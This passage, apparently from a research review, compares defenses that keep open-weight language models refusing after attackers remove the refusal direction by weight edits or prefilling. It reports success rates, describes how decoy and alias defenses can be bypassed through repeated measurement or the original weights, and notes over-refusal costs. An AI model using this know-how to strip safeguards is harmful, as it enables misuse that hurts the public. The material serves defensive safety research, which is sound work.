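A less capable model sometimes fails to produce a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse, which could make TAR look more resistant than it is. But low capability is unlikely to fully explain the result. The undefended 1-billion-parameter Llama is also a weak model, and the edit still raised its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails to 68%. The unedited TAR model also scored 29% on HarmBench, so it could write answers that the judge considered harmful.

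The edit damaged the TAR model in a way that its MMLU score did not show. After one preselected edit, MMLU accuracy was 48.4%, a point higher than before. But on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 28.9 to 21.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The same measure rose for the undefended and SEAM models. An attacker who edits a TAR model therefore seems to get a model that writes worse, which a count of successful answers does not measure.

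Kuo and colleagues suggest another reason for TAR's resistance. They plotted the three edited models' activations while the models wrote their answers. The activations for harmful and harmless requests stayed furthest apart in the TAR model, followed by SEAM and then the undefended model, which is also the order of their resistance. The researchers conclude that a model needs to keep distinguishing harmful requests after the edit in order to refuse them. The idea is plausible, but a comparison of three models cannot establish whether the separation causes the resistance. Refusing harmful requests more often may be enough to keep the activations apart, since they were recorded as the models wrote their answers.

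### Smaller models and other families

TAR's resistance weakened as the models grew. With the full search on BeaverTails, the edit's success against TAR rose from 16% at 1 billion parameters to 22% at 3 billion and 26% at 8 billion. Larger models have more layers, so the full search also tried more variants on them. To rule out that explanation, the researchers drew 20 variants at random for each size:

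| Test set | Defense | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 28 | 19 | 39 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 42 | 17 | 49 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 7 | 52 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 12 | 19 | 66 |

TAR's rates still rose on all three test sets, and on AdvBench they jumped from 7% to 52% between the two larger sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model belongs to an earlier release of Llama than the smaller ones, so size may not be the only cause. But testing TAR on a small model could easily mislead a developer about how it performs on a large one. The study included no model above 8 billion parameters, and the open-weight models that cause the most concern are far larger.

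SEAM was most resistant at 3 billion parameters, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers combined the edit with prefilling. With the full search on BeaverTails, the edit succeeded on 41% of requests alone and 80% with prefilling. Adding prefilling made the edit less effective against the two smaller TAR models, so an attacker would have to try the edit both with and without it.

The results also varied by model family. Among the models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the edit raised the rate on BeaverTails to 26% for Qwen with TAR and 76% for Gemma with TAR, compared with 93% for the undefended Gemma. TAR therefore gave Gemma little protection, and the defended model also had a high rate of over-refusal, refusing 13.5% of harmless instructions before the attack. SEAM held the edited Qwen to 16%, the lowest rate for any of the Qwen models, but prefilling alone raised the SEAM version's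 rate from 1% to 34%. Neither defense protected all three families from both attacks.

A separate study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, supports the result for self-destructive defenses such as SEAM. It tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive defense, Qwen3.5-9B, and a small model whose developers had built safety into its pre-training. The attacks removed the refusal direction from the activations as the model ran, or combined prefilling with malicious standing instructions, and harmful answers increased substantially. The study did not edit the weights, but using weight edits to remove the same direction throughout the model should have nearly the same effect.

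### What the defenses' designers promised

The designers of these defenses can reply that they promised resistance only to fine-tuning. This is largely true of TAR, since Tamirisa and colleagues left other kinds of tampering to future work. It would be unfair to say they claimed protection against an edit they never tested.

But their description of the problem is broader than their experiments. They define a tampering attack as one that directly modifies the weights, and they limit the attacker mainly by computing power. The edit fits that definition and needs much less computing power than the 500 steps of fine-tuning they allow. They also present tamper resistance as a way for developers to reduce foreseeable misuse and the legal liability that may follow. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider every attack that needs little computing power, including those a defense's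 designers chose not to study.

Kuo and colleagues overstate their case when they write that these defenses assume an attacker must add harmful capabilities by fine-tuning. The refusal version of TAR rests on a narrower mistaken assumption, that an attacker will use training to remove the model's refusals. There would be little reason to preserve those refusals unless the model already had harmful knowledge to withhold.

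The designers could also object to how Kuo and colleagues trained the defended models. For TAR, Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 training steps, while the original used 64. They chose shorter attacks to balance refusals of harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that longer simulated attacks made the model resist fine-tuning for longer, but nobody knows whether longer attacks would also help against the edit. Kuo and colleagues also ran 750 rounds of this training, compared with 100 for the original refusal version. The results therefore describe another team's reproductions of TAR and SEAM, and the designers' own models might do better or worse.

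### Restricting dangerous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues reported much better results for TAR at restricting dangerous knowledge than at preserving refusals, but they tested the knowledge version only with fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues did not test that version, and Hossain and colleagues left knowledge restriction out of their experiments. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) is more relevant because it changes models' weights and activations to test methods for removing harmful capabilities, though these changes do not necessarily include removing a refusal direction.

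The knowledge version may hold up better. Before the simulated attacks begin, the developer trains the model to move its activations on dangerous text toward random vectors, using a different one for each fragment. The model then gives wrong answers instead of refusing, so removing a refusal direction would not restore the correct answers. The random vectors would also tend to cancel out when averaged, which might leave no single direction to find.

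The retest by Qi and colleagues indicated that a TAR model's weights still contained the information, and an edit designed to recover it might make some of it available again. The refusal results neither support nor refute TAR's claims about dangerous knowledge.

### Experiments that would settle the open questions

A better test of TAR would start with the weights its designers released, as Hossain and colleagues did for fine-tuning, and would include the knowledge version. Testers who train a defense themselves should train several copies with different random seeds, because the tables for the 1-billion-parameter Llama suggest that two runs of the same method can differ by more than some of the defenses do.

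The testers should report the success of one preselected edit and of the full search for every model, including the undefended one. The unedited models should get as many tries as the edited ones, such as 96 answers to each request. Two judges should score the same answers, and people should check a sample. It would also help to count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text separately, because a defense that leaves an edited model refusing is different from one that leaves it producing nonsense.

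Testers need to measure capability and success rate on the same edited copy. Hossain and colleagues' limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy would work equally well for edits. In their fine-tuning experiments, when that accuracy fell by 10% or more, scores on each of four other capability tests did too in 79% to 89% of cases. But the edited TAR model's result on Alpaca shows why one multiple-choice test may not be enough for edits. To see how much of TAR's resistance comes from its lower capability, testers could compare it with an undefended model that has a similar MMLU score.

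The attacks should vary as well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that safeguards that resist some kinds of tampering can fail against others, and recommends testing fine-tuning, edits, changes to activations and pruning, which deletes parts of a model. Brugere and colleagues come closer to this than earlier researchers did. Their tests cover seven defenses, eight base models and five attacks, four of which are variants of the edit. They say that when earlier researchers tested a new defense against the edit, they compared it with at most four others, but Muhamed and colleagues had already compared theirs with six on Llama-3-8B, though not with TAR or SEAM.

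Developers could run many of these tests before releasing a model, since the edit takes little compute compared with training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering test results.

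## Defenses built against data-free edits: mechanisms and their authors' own tests

Neither TAR nor SEAM includes the data-free edit in its training. Since 2024, researchers have developed defenses that account for it and found that some older defenses against jailbreak prompts can also resist it. Some of these defenses train the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. Others spread refusal more widely through the model, mislead an attacker who tries to measure the direction, or shrink the difference that the attacker measures.

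Most of the results come from each defense's designers, who chose their own models, attacks and judges. A defense with a lower figure is therefore not necessarily better than one with a higher figure.

### Practicing the edit during training

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReFAT to protect models from jailbreak prompts. The researchers had compared activations on plain harmful requests with those on the same requests disguised by four jailbreak methods. The disguises moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and when the researchers restored the usual refusal signal, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Removing the refusal direction during training could therefore simulate many different jailbreaks.

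ReFAT is a cheap form of adversarial training, which prepares a model for the worst disturbance an attacker could cause:

maximize over θ: E[ min over δ of z(H + δ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, H is its activations on a harmful request, and δ is a disturbance of limited size. The score z is high when the model is more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. Finding the worst δ usually takes a lot of computation because it requires a separate search for every example. ReFAT skips the search and removes the refusal direction, using that change as δ.

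For each batch of training data, the developer measures the refusal direction from a random sample of requests, removes it from the model's activations on harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The model has to learn to recognize harm from other signals. Like Marshall and colleagues, Yu and colleagues set the refusal coordinate to its average on harmless requests, because setting it to zero had damaged the model in early trials.

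Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made three models more resistant to a range of jailbreaks. Muhamed and colleagues later tested a ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B by removing the refusal direction as the model ran. Under this attack, it answered 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. But without an attack, it answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model.

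DeepRefusal removes the direction at random places instead. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measure one refusal direction before training starts and keep it fixed. During training, they change each activation vector h as follows:

h′ = h − Q · M · (r · h) r

The vector r is the refusal direction with length 1, so (r · h) r is the part of h that lies along it. Q is randomly set to 1 or 0 for each layer, and M for each position in the text. Each is 1 with probability p, so when p is 0.5, the removal affects about a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. Because the signal is removed at random places, the model cannot learn to restore refusal at just one point. In some examples, the researchers also start the reply with 20 to 25 fragments of a harmful answer and train the model to switch to a refusal.

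DeepRefusal training took about 45 minutes on one processor. With the refusal direction removed, the original Llama-3-8B answered 92.5% of harmful requests, and DeepRefusal reduced this to 0.2%. The rate fell from 78.9% to zero for Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% for Llama-2-7B. After ordinary refusal training on the same data, all three models still answered more than 70% of harmful requests, so randomly removing the refusal direction during training accounts for most of the improvement.

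The results for Llama-3-8B show that the choice of p matters a great deal. The harmless requests in this test come from sets designed to provoke over-refusal.

| Probability p | Harmful requests answered after removal of the direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

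Protection appears suddenly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, while over-refusal keeps rising. A developer who sets p slightly too low gets almost no benefit. For p = 0.5, the paper reports 0.2% instead of 3.3% in its main results and does not explain the difference, which is small compared with the overall effect.

Xie and colleagues also tried remeasuring the direction during training. The new directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, and the resulting model answered 75.8% of harmful requests after the attack. ReFAT also measures the direction repeatedly, but it did well in the test by Muhamed and colleagues. The two methods differ in several other ways, so it is unclear why repeated measurement failed only in the first.

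ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove the direction from activations. ART, short for abliteration-resistant tuning, edits the weights during training, as an attacker would. Kuo and colleagues proposed it to fill the gap they had found in TAR and SEAM. Its objective includes P(θ), the weights after a projection:

minimize over θ: −γ₁ · log CE(P(θ); harmful answers) + γ₂ · CE(θ; harmless text)

CE is the average prediction error, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part counts. At every training step, the developer measures a refusal direction in each layer, tries removing each one, and keeps the edit that most improves the model's prediction of harmful answers. The developer then calculates the weight change that would make the edited copy worse at predicting those answers and applies it to the original weights. TAR uses the same shortcut but simulates a fine-tuning run instead of an edit.

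On Gemma-3-1B, ART lowered the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, or from 96% to 67% when the edit was combined with prefilling. Before any attack, ART raised the model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from zero to 11%. ART does not always increase refusals of harmless instructions, though. Adding it to a model that already had TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%, and lowered the edit's success rate from 76% to 55%.

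On Llama-3.1-8B, ART reduced the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but had no effect on fine-tuning, which succeeded on 76.8% of requests with ART and 76.6% without it. When ART was added to TAR, the success rate was 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning, so each defense partly blocked an attack that the other missed. Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from DeepRefusal's scope, and Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker who does not use it. These defenses therefore leave fine-tuning unaddressed, whereas TAR and SEAM leave data-free edits unaddressed.

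ART also doesn't train the edited model to refuse. It only makes harmful answers less probable after an edit, and a model can meet that goal by being vague. Brugere and colleagues give the example of an ART model that, when asked for help with a controversial blog headline, replied that it was not sure what "controversial" meant.

### Spreading or reshaping refusal

Ordinary refusals are short and very similar to one another. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this makes refusal easy to find and remove. They trained models to give a longer refusal with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, a clear statement that the model will not help, and a short ethical reason. For example, a model asked about faking email addresses for fraud explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques,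 and then describes the damage that fraud causes.

The training set had 4,289 harmful requests, with extended refusals written by GPT-4o, and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The researchers fine-tuned three models on it. They then edited each model with every candidate refusal direction and kept the edit that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of the answers coherent.

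| Model | Refusals before the edit | Refusals after the edit | Coherent answers after the edit | MMLU before the edit | MMLU after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusal | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusal | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
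| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusal | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The edit also did more damage to the defended models than to the originals. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5 in the smallest defended model but only from 24.1 to 24.7 in its original version. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's general abilities. They also found that the edit reduced the distance between the average internal representations of harmful and harmless requests by 38% in the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and by 13% in the defended version.

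The position of the refusal may matter as much as its length. An attacker usually measures the refusal direction just before the model starts to answer, when an ordinary model is about to write "I cannot". At that point, a model with extended refusals is about to write an overview, and it refuses only some sentences later, so the measurement may miss much of what causes the refusal.

The refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, and an edited model that gave the neutral overview and then stopped would count as having refused. The main comparison is with the original models, which had not been trained on thousands of additional refusals. A fairer control would be a model trained on the same requests with short refusals. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training helped little, which suggests that the longer form matters,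 although they used different data and mostly different models.

With circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer trains the model to redirect its activations on harmful material so that it cannot assemble the information needed for a harmful answer. This does not depend on the model refusing, so removing the refusal direction does not necessarily undo it. However, the model tends to produce gibberish where a clear refusal would be more useful.

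When Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, it answered 1.1% of harmful requests. Xie and colleagues measured 1.2% using the direction found in the defended model itself, but 48.0% using the direction from the original model. At least some of this model's protection seems to come from making the direction hard to measure. The reverse held for Llama-2-7B, where the defended model's own direction gave 66.0% and the original's gave 7.9%.

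Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama-3-8B's arithmetic score from 75.4% to 42.8%. This is probably a mistake, because their table gives the circuit-breaker version of Mistral-7B exactly the same arithmetic and MMLU scores. Muhamed and colleagues found that the defense lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by only half a point.

LAT, or latent adversarial training, searches during training for disturbances to the activations that would make the model misbehave, and trains the model to behave safely despite them. ReFAT replaces this search with a single known disturbance. Results for LAT conflict. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3-8B trained with LAT answered 6.8% of harmful requests in Muhamed and colleagues' test and 91.0% in Xie and colleagues' test. The two papers cite different versions of LAT, which may explain the gap. The model with the 6.8% rate already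 refused most alarming-sounding harmless requests before any attack, answering only 20.8% of them.

RepBend reshapes the model's internal representations during fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues measured a rate of 4.8% for it on Llama-3-8B, and the model still answered 98.4% of the harmless requests that sound alarming. They suggest that this kind of training can spread refusal across many weights, which makes it harder to remove with an edit.

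### Misleading the attacker's measurement

How well the attacker's edit works depends on how accurately the attacker measures the refusal direction. Two defenses leave the model's refusal in place and try to make that measurement wrong.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, a method that changes the signal that carries refusal between parts of a model. In the layers that matter most, AMRA finds the refusal component in what each weight matrix writes to the shared activations and replaces it with a random vector, called an alias. It then adjusts the later matrices that read those activations so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal.

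Suppose a matrix produces (4, 2) for a harmful request, and the first number carries refusal. With the alias (0.2, −0.5), the edited matrix drops the 4, leaving (0, 2), and adds four times the alias, (0.8, −2), which gives (0.8, 0). A later matrix can still recover the 4 by multiplying the first number by five. An attacker could measure the alias instead of the old direction. But if each matrix has its own alias, the refusal signal points in different directions in different parts of the model, so removing one direction leaves the rest.

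Truong measured the results with a refusal score, which is not a percentage and is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. The edit lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 10.03 to 5.69 without AMRA and from 10.24 to 7.85 with it. Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 7.12 to −16.01 without AMRA and from 7.20 to −1.31 with it, so the defended Gemma kept much more of its refusal but still lost most of it. The paper also reports success rates for harmful requests, but the undefended models' rates are only 2%, so these figures probably describe the models before the edit. They therefore leave it unclear how many harmful requests the edited models would answer.

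AMRA lowered Llama's score on arithmetic problems only slightly, from 70.2% to 68.8%, but Gemma's fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes Gemma's steeper drop to the larger changes selected for it in the search for good settings.

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), by Muhamed and colleagues, adds a false signal that drowns out the real one. The developer measures the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then picks a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each of these neurons now reads the refusal coordinate, a, and writes a decoy vector at right angles to the refusal direction. The size of the decoy is proportional to:

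g(a) = β a² · σ(βa)

β is a setting, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a harmful request at a = 4 produces a decoy of about 15.7, and a harmless one at a = 1 produces about 0.7. The two requests differ by 3 along the refusal direction and by 15 along the decoy. An attacker who measures the total difference gets a direction that is mostly decoy.

The developer keeps all the other weights fixed and optimizes the decoys for four goals. The model must still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally, and its output must change as little as possible under a simulated attack. It must also favor a refusal from the first word. Without this last goal, the model learned to begin with "Sure, I'd be happy to" and switch to a refusal mid-sentence. The decoys need to be optimized, because the attack still succeeds on 72.3% of requests when they are random.

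Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO on six models by removing the refusal direction from each model's activations as it ran. The last two columns give the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model answered before the attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DDO | Harmless requests answered, no defense | Harmless requests answered, DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
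| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.8% | 94.8% | 91.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 5.0% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 8.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% |

One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single processor, though a developer needs several runs to find good settings. A stronger attack, which edited the weights and kept the best of 200 attempts, succeeded on 18% of requests against the defended Llama and 88.7% against the original.

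Moving the refusal direction is not enough to stop the attack. When Muhamed and colleagues rotated it, the attack still succeeded on 68% of requests, because an attacker who measures the defended model finds the direction in its new position.

AMRA and DDO both fail if the attacker can get the original weights and edit those instead of the defended copy. They can therefore protect a new model if applied before its first release, but not Llama-3-8B or the other models in these tests, whose original weights are already public. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that websites hosting models could apply DDO to the modified versions that users upload. That would help only if the unprotected version was not available elsewhere.

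### What the decoy bound guarantees

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the directions an attacker removes can match the real refusal directions. They call this match the overlap. It is 0 when the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 when they share a direction:

overlap ≤ ρ_R ÷ (σ_k − ρ)

The attacker removes k directions at once, and σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy. The rest of the measured difference, without the decoys, has size ρ, and the refusal part of that remainder has size ρ_R. The bound holds only if σ_k is larger than ρ and the decoys are exactly perpendicular to refusal.

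Suppose ρ and ρ_R are both 1, and there is one decoy of strength 10. If the attacker removes one direction, the overlap is at most 1 ÷ (10 − 1) = 1/9, so the removed direction is at least 83 degrees from the refusal direction. If the attacker removes two directions, the bound gives no protection because there is no second decoy.

The developer can spread the decoys over more directions, but each then becomes weaker. The total energy, which is the sum of the squared strengths, is 100 here, so four equal decoys have a strength of 5 each (4 × 5² = 100). The bound becomes 1 ÷ (5 − 1) = 1/4 and now covers an attacker who removes up to four directions. When an experiment increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, the success rate of an attacker who removed one direction rose from 10% to 27%, while that of an attacker who removed 16 fell from 5% to 2%.

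The bound applies to a single set of measurements. An attacker can remove what those measurements reveal, run the edited model and measure again. In the example with one decoy, the first removal takes out most of the decoy and leaves a difference that is mainly refusal, so the second measurement is much closer to the real direction. Muhamed and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover repeated measurement, and all the defenses they tested weakened under it.

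A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing. Removing the whole direction of the difference between two averages makes them equal wherever the attacker measures them, even if the difference consists mostly of decoys. Refusal survives only if the signal persists in other layers or in a form that averages don't capture. To connect overlap with harmful answers, Muhamed and colleagues have to assume that compliance rises at most in proportion to overlap. The experiments are therefore better evidence for DDO than the theorem is.

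Real models may not meet the theorem's conditions either. DDO places its decoys at right angles to one measured refusal direction. But Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, so a decoy could partly align with one of the others.

### Shrinking the difference between averages

INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase, tries to leave the attacker with almost no difference to measure. Its training reduces a quantity called separability, which compares the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction with how widely each group is spread:

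separability = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)² ÷ (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, separability is 4² ÷ 2 = 8. If the means are 2.2 and 2 with the same variances, it is 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02, and the two groups overlap almost completely. The model cannot lower separability by shrinking all its activations, because making every number ten times smaller divides both the squared gap and the variances by 100. It can lower it by bringing the means together or spreading the groups out, and in the experiments it did both.

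Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and record the model's activations on them.
2. Select the 64 requests from each group that are easiest to tell apart.
3. Measure the refusal direction on these requests and adjust the model to reduce separability along it.
4. Train the model to keep giving its original refusals and its original helpful answers, and to refuse even after a compliant opening.

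Selecting the most separable requests stops the model from improving only on easy cases. The method needs no harmful answers because the original model supplies both the refusals and the helpful answers.

Brugere and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 1 with a version of the StrongREJECT grader. On Qwen2.5-7B, the plain edit scored 0.80 without INSEP and 0.05 with it. The affine version of the edit, which uses the harmless average as its reference point, scored 0.58 without INSEP and 0.06 with it. The defense left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 78%. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, INSEP lowered the plain edit's average score from 0.46 to 0.08.

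Part of this protection comes from the fourth step. When the researchers trained Qwen without the separability term and chose training requests at random, the plain edit scored 0.43, roughly halfway between the undefended model and full INSEP. Harm scores were also low without the training on helpful answers, but only because the model often refused harmless requests or wrote incoherent text.

A model can keep refusing after the averages for harmful and harmless requests match if the two groups differ in how two numbers combine. Suppose harmless requests produce either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and harmful ones produce either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and each number takes the same values in both. A later layer can still separate the groups by whether the two numbers have the same sign, and the model can refuse when the signs differ. With real samples, the averages would differ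 slightly by chance, so the attacker would remove a mostly arbitrary direction.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference between the averages nearly vanished after training, although the measurements do not show exactly how the model decides to refuse. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along the measured refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is close to chance. The average cosine similarity between refusal directions from separate sets of requests also fell, from 0.99 to about 0.8, so two attackers with different requests would find noticeably different directions.

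The activations still contained information about harm. A standard statistical method that accounts for their spread found another direction that separated harmful from harmless requests 99.9% of the time. But removing this direction from the INSEP model did little to stop refusals, giving a harm score of only 0.04, about the same as the plain edit. The direction also separated the two groups in the first layer of the original model, before any processing related to refusal, so Brugere and colleagues think it reflects the subject of the request and not the decision to refuse.

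When the attacker used requests from a collection not used to train INSEP, the edit still scored 0.03 on the defended model, compared with 0.49 on the original. The attacker's choice of where to measure mattered more. INSEP normally reduces separability only at the last position of the prompt, and an attacker who also searched several earlier positions raised the worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training the defense on the last five positions lowered that score to 0.13 but took 500 rounds instead of 150.

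Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against an attacker who finds a direction by optimization, using the method of Wollschläger and colleagues. That method does not rely on a difference between averages, so INSEP may protect less well against it. However, the method needs harmful answers as targets, and the attacker could not easily get these from an INSEP model. They would have to come from another model, which is easy while undefended models are available.

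## Comparative benchmarks: which defenses survive the same tests

Two groups have put several defenses through the same tests. Muhamed and colleagues, who designed DDO, published their comparison in September 2026. Brugere and colleagues, who designed INSEP, published theirs in November. Each group's own defense ranked at or near the top, and neither group tested the other's. DDO appeared after Brugere and colleagues had run their tests.

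Both comparisons include circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT, and the results seem to conflict. Circuit breakers and ReFAT almost completely stopped an attack on Llama-3-8B in the September tests, but gave Qwen2.5-7B almost no protection in the November tests.

### Seven defenses on eight models

Brugere and colleagues trained every defense themselves on each of eight instruction-trained models, instead of downloading versions released by others. The models came from six families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the defenses, INSEP, ART, AMRA and ReFAT, account for the removal of a refusal direction. The researchers added circuit breakers, LAT and Booster to see whether more general protection would also help.

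The researchers tested each defended model against five attacks: the plain edit, the affine edit, an edit that removes several directions, an automated search for the best edit, and prefilling. To measure how much the results varied by chance, they trained each defense three times and ran each of the three simpler edits with three samples of requests. This gave 33 measurements of harm for each defense on each model.

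A version of the StrongREJECT grader scored harm, and a second judge measured coherence (the share of responses that are well-formed text), directness (the share that address the question) and over-refusal. The composite score combines these with MMLU accuracy:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × capability retained

Capability retained is the defended model's MMLU score divided by the undefended model's, capped at 1. The formula uses only the lowest behavior score, so a low refusal rate cannot offset gibberish output.

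On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks average 0.0754. Its lowest behavior score is 0.936, for over-refusal, and it kept all of its MMLU accuracy:

(1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.865

AMRA's average harm is lower, at 0.0632, so a comparison of harm alone would rank it above INSEP. But only 52.7% of its responses address the question, only 53.8% are coherent, and its MMLU score is 84.8% of the original:

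(1 − 0.0632) × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.419

The undefended Qwen model scores 0.470, so by this measure AMRA is worse than no defense. When asked about making a replica document for a prank, one AMRA model produced the heading "Document Number 001" and then repeated it in garbled form. A harm grader gives text like that a low score, as it does a refusal. AMRA's three training runs on Qwen also gave very different results, so its average may not describe any one of them well.

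Other defenses also lowered harm scores but damaged the model. LAT lowered the harm score of Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the model then refused about 87% of harmless requests. Circuit breakers lowered Mistral-7B's score to 0.011, but more than a third of its responses were incoherent. On six of the eight models, another defense had a lower harm score than INSEP, but Brugere and colleagues found that it had damaged the model every time.

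The table gives averages over all models, except in the last column, which shows each defense's lowest behavior score on any model. AMRA's figures exclude Phi-4 because its design does not suit the method.

| Defense | Harm | Composite | Composite using only the worst attack | Lowest behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.621 |
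| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.928 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.170 |

A model with no defense scores 0.469, and circuit breakers, in second place, score less than 0.1 higher. The worst-attack column is more relevant to a publisher, since an attacker can try all five methods and keep the best result. INSEP's score hardly changes between the two columns, while LAT's falls by more than half. On Qwen2.5-7B, LAT held harm to 0.002 under prefilling and 0.109 under the affine edit, but harm reached 0.608 under the plain edit and 0.862 under the automated search.

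The automated search was the strongest attack on all eight undefended models, with an average harm of 0.82 compared with 0.46 for the plain edit. A developer who tests only the plain edit will therefore underestimate the danger.

INSEP has weaknesses too. On Mistral-7B, its composite score was 0.629, barely ahead of ART's 0.614. On Phi-4, it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from about 10% to 22%.

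The composite also doesn't appear to measure how capable a model would be after an attack. The behavior and MMLU scores appear to describe the defended models before any attack, so they measure how much the defense degrades the model for ordinary users.

### Seven defenses on Llama-3-8B

Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with six trained defenses on Llama-3-8B, using the versions their designers had released. Two of the six, Triplet and Triplet-Adv, train the model so that its activations on harmful requests lie close to those for refusals and far from those for compliance. Triplet-Adv also disturbs the activations during training.

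The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over three judges. The second column shows the results when the researchers removed refusal directions from the activations as the model ran. The third shows the results for the best of 200 automated attempts to edit the weights. The last column instead gives the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack.

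| Defense | No attack | Directions removed | Automated weight edit | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 0.0 | 6.8 | 82.3 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 0.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Triplet-Adv | 25.6 | 7.7 | 30.0 | 96.8 |
| DDO | 0.4 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 91.6 |

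Every defense looks useful in the second column, but in the third, LAT and ReFAT are almost as weak as no defense. RepBend did best against the automated edit, ahead of DDO. Triplet's score of zero is less impressive than it seems, because the edit also degraded the model's text.

Oddly, removing the refusal directions from the model with circuit breakers lowered the share of harmful requests it answered from 11.3% to 1.1%. On Yi-1.5-9B with circuit breakers, the share fell from 50.3% to zero. The undefended Yi answered 27.0% without an attack, so an attacker could get more harmful answers by using the defended model unmodified, and the zero does not show that it was safe. A fair comparison should count the higher of the two rates, with or without the attack.

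### Why the two comparisons disagree

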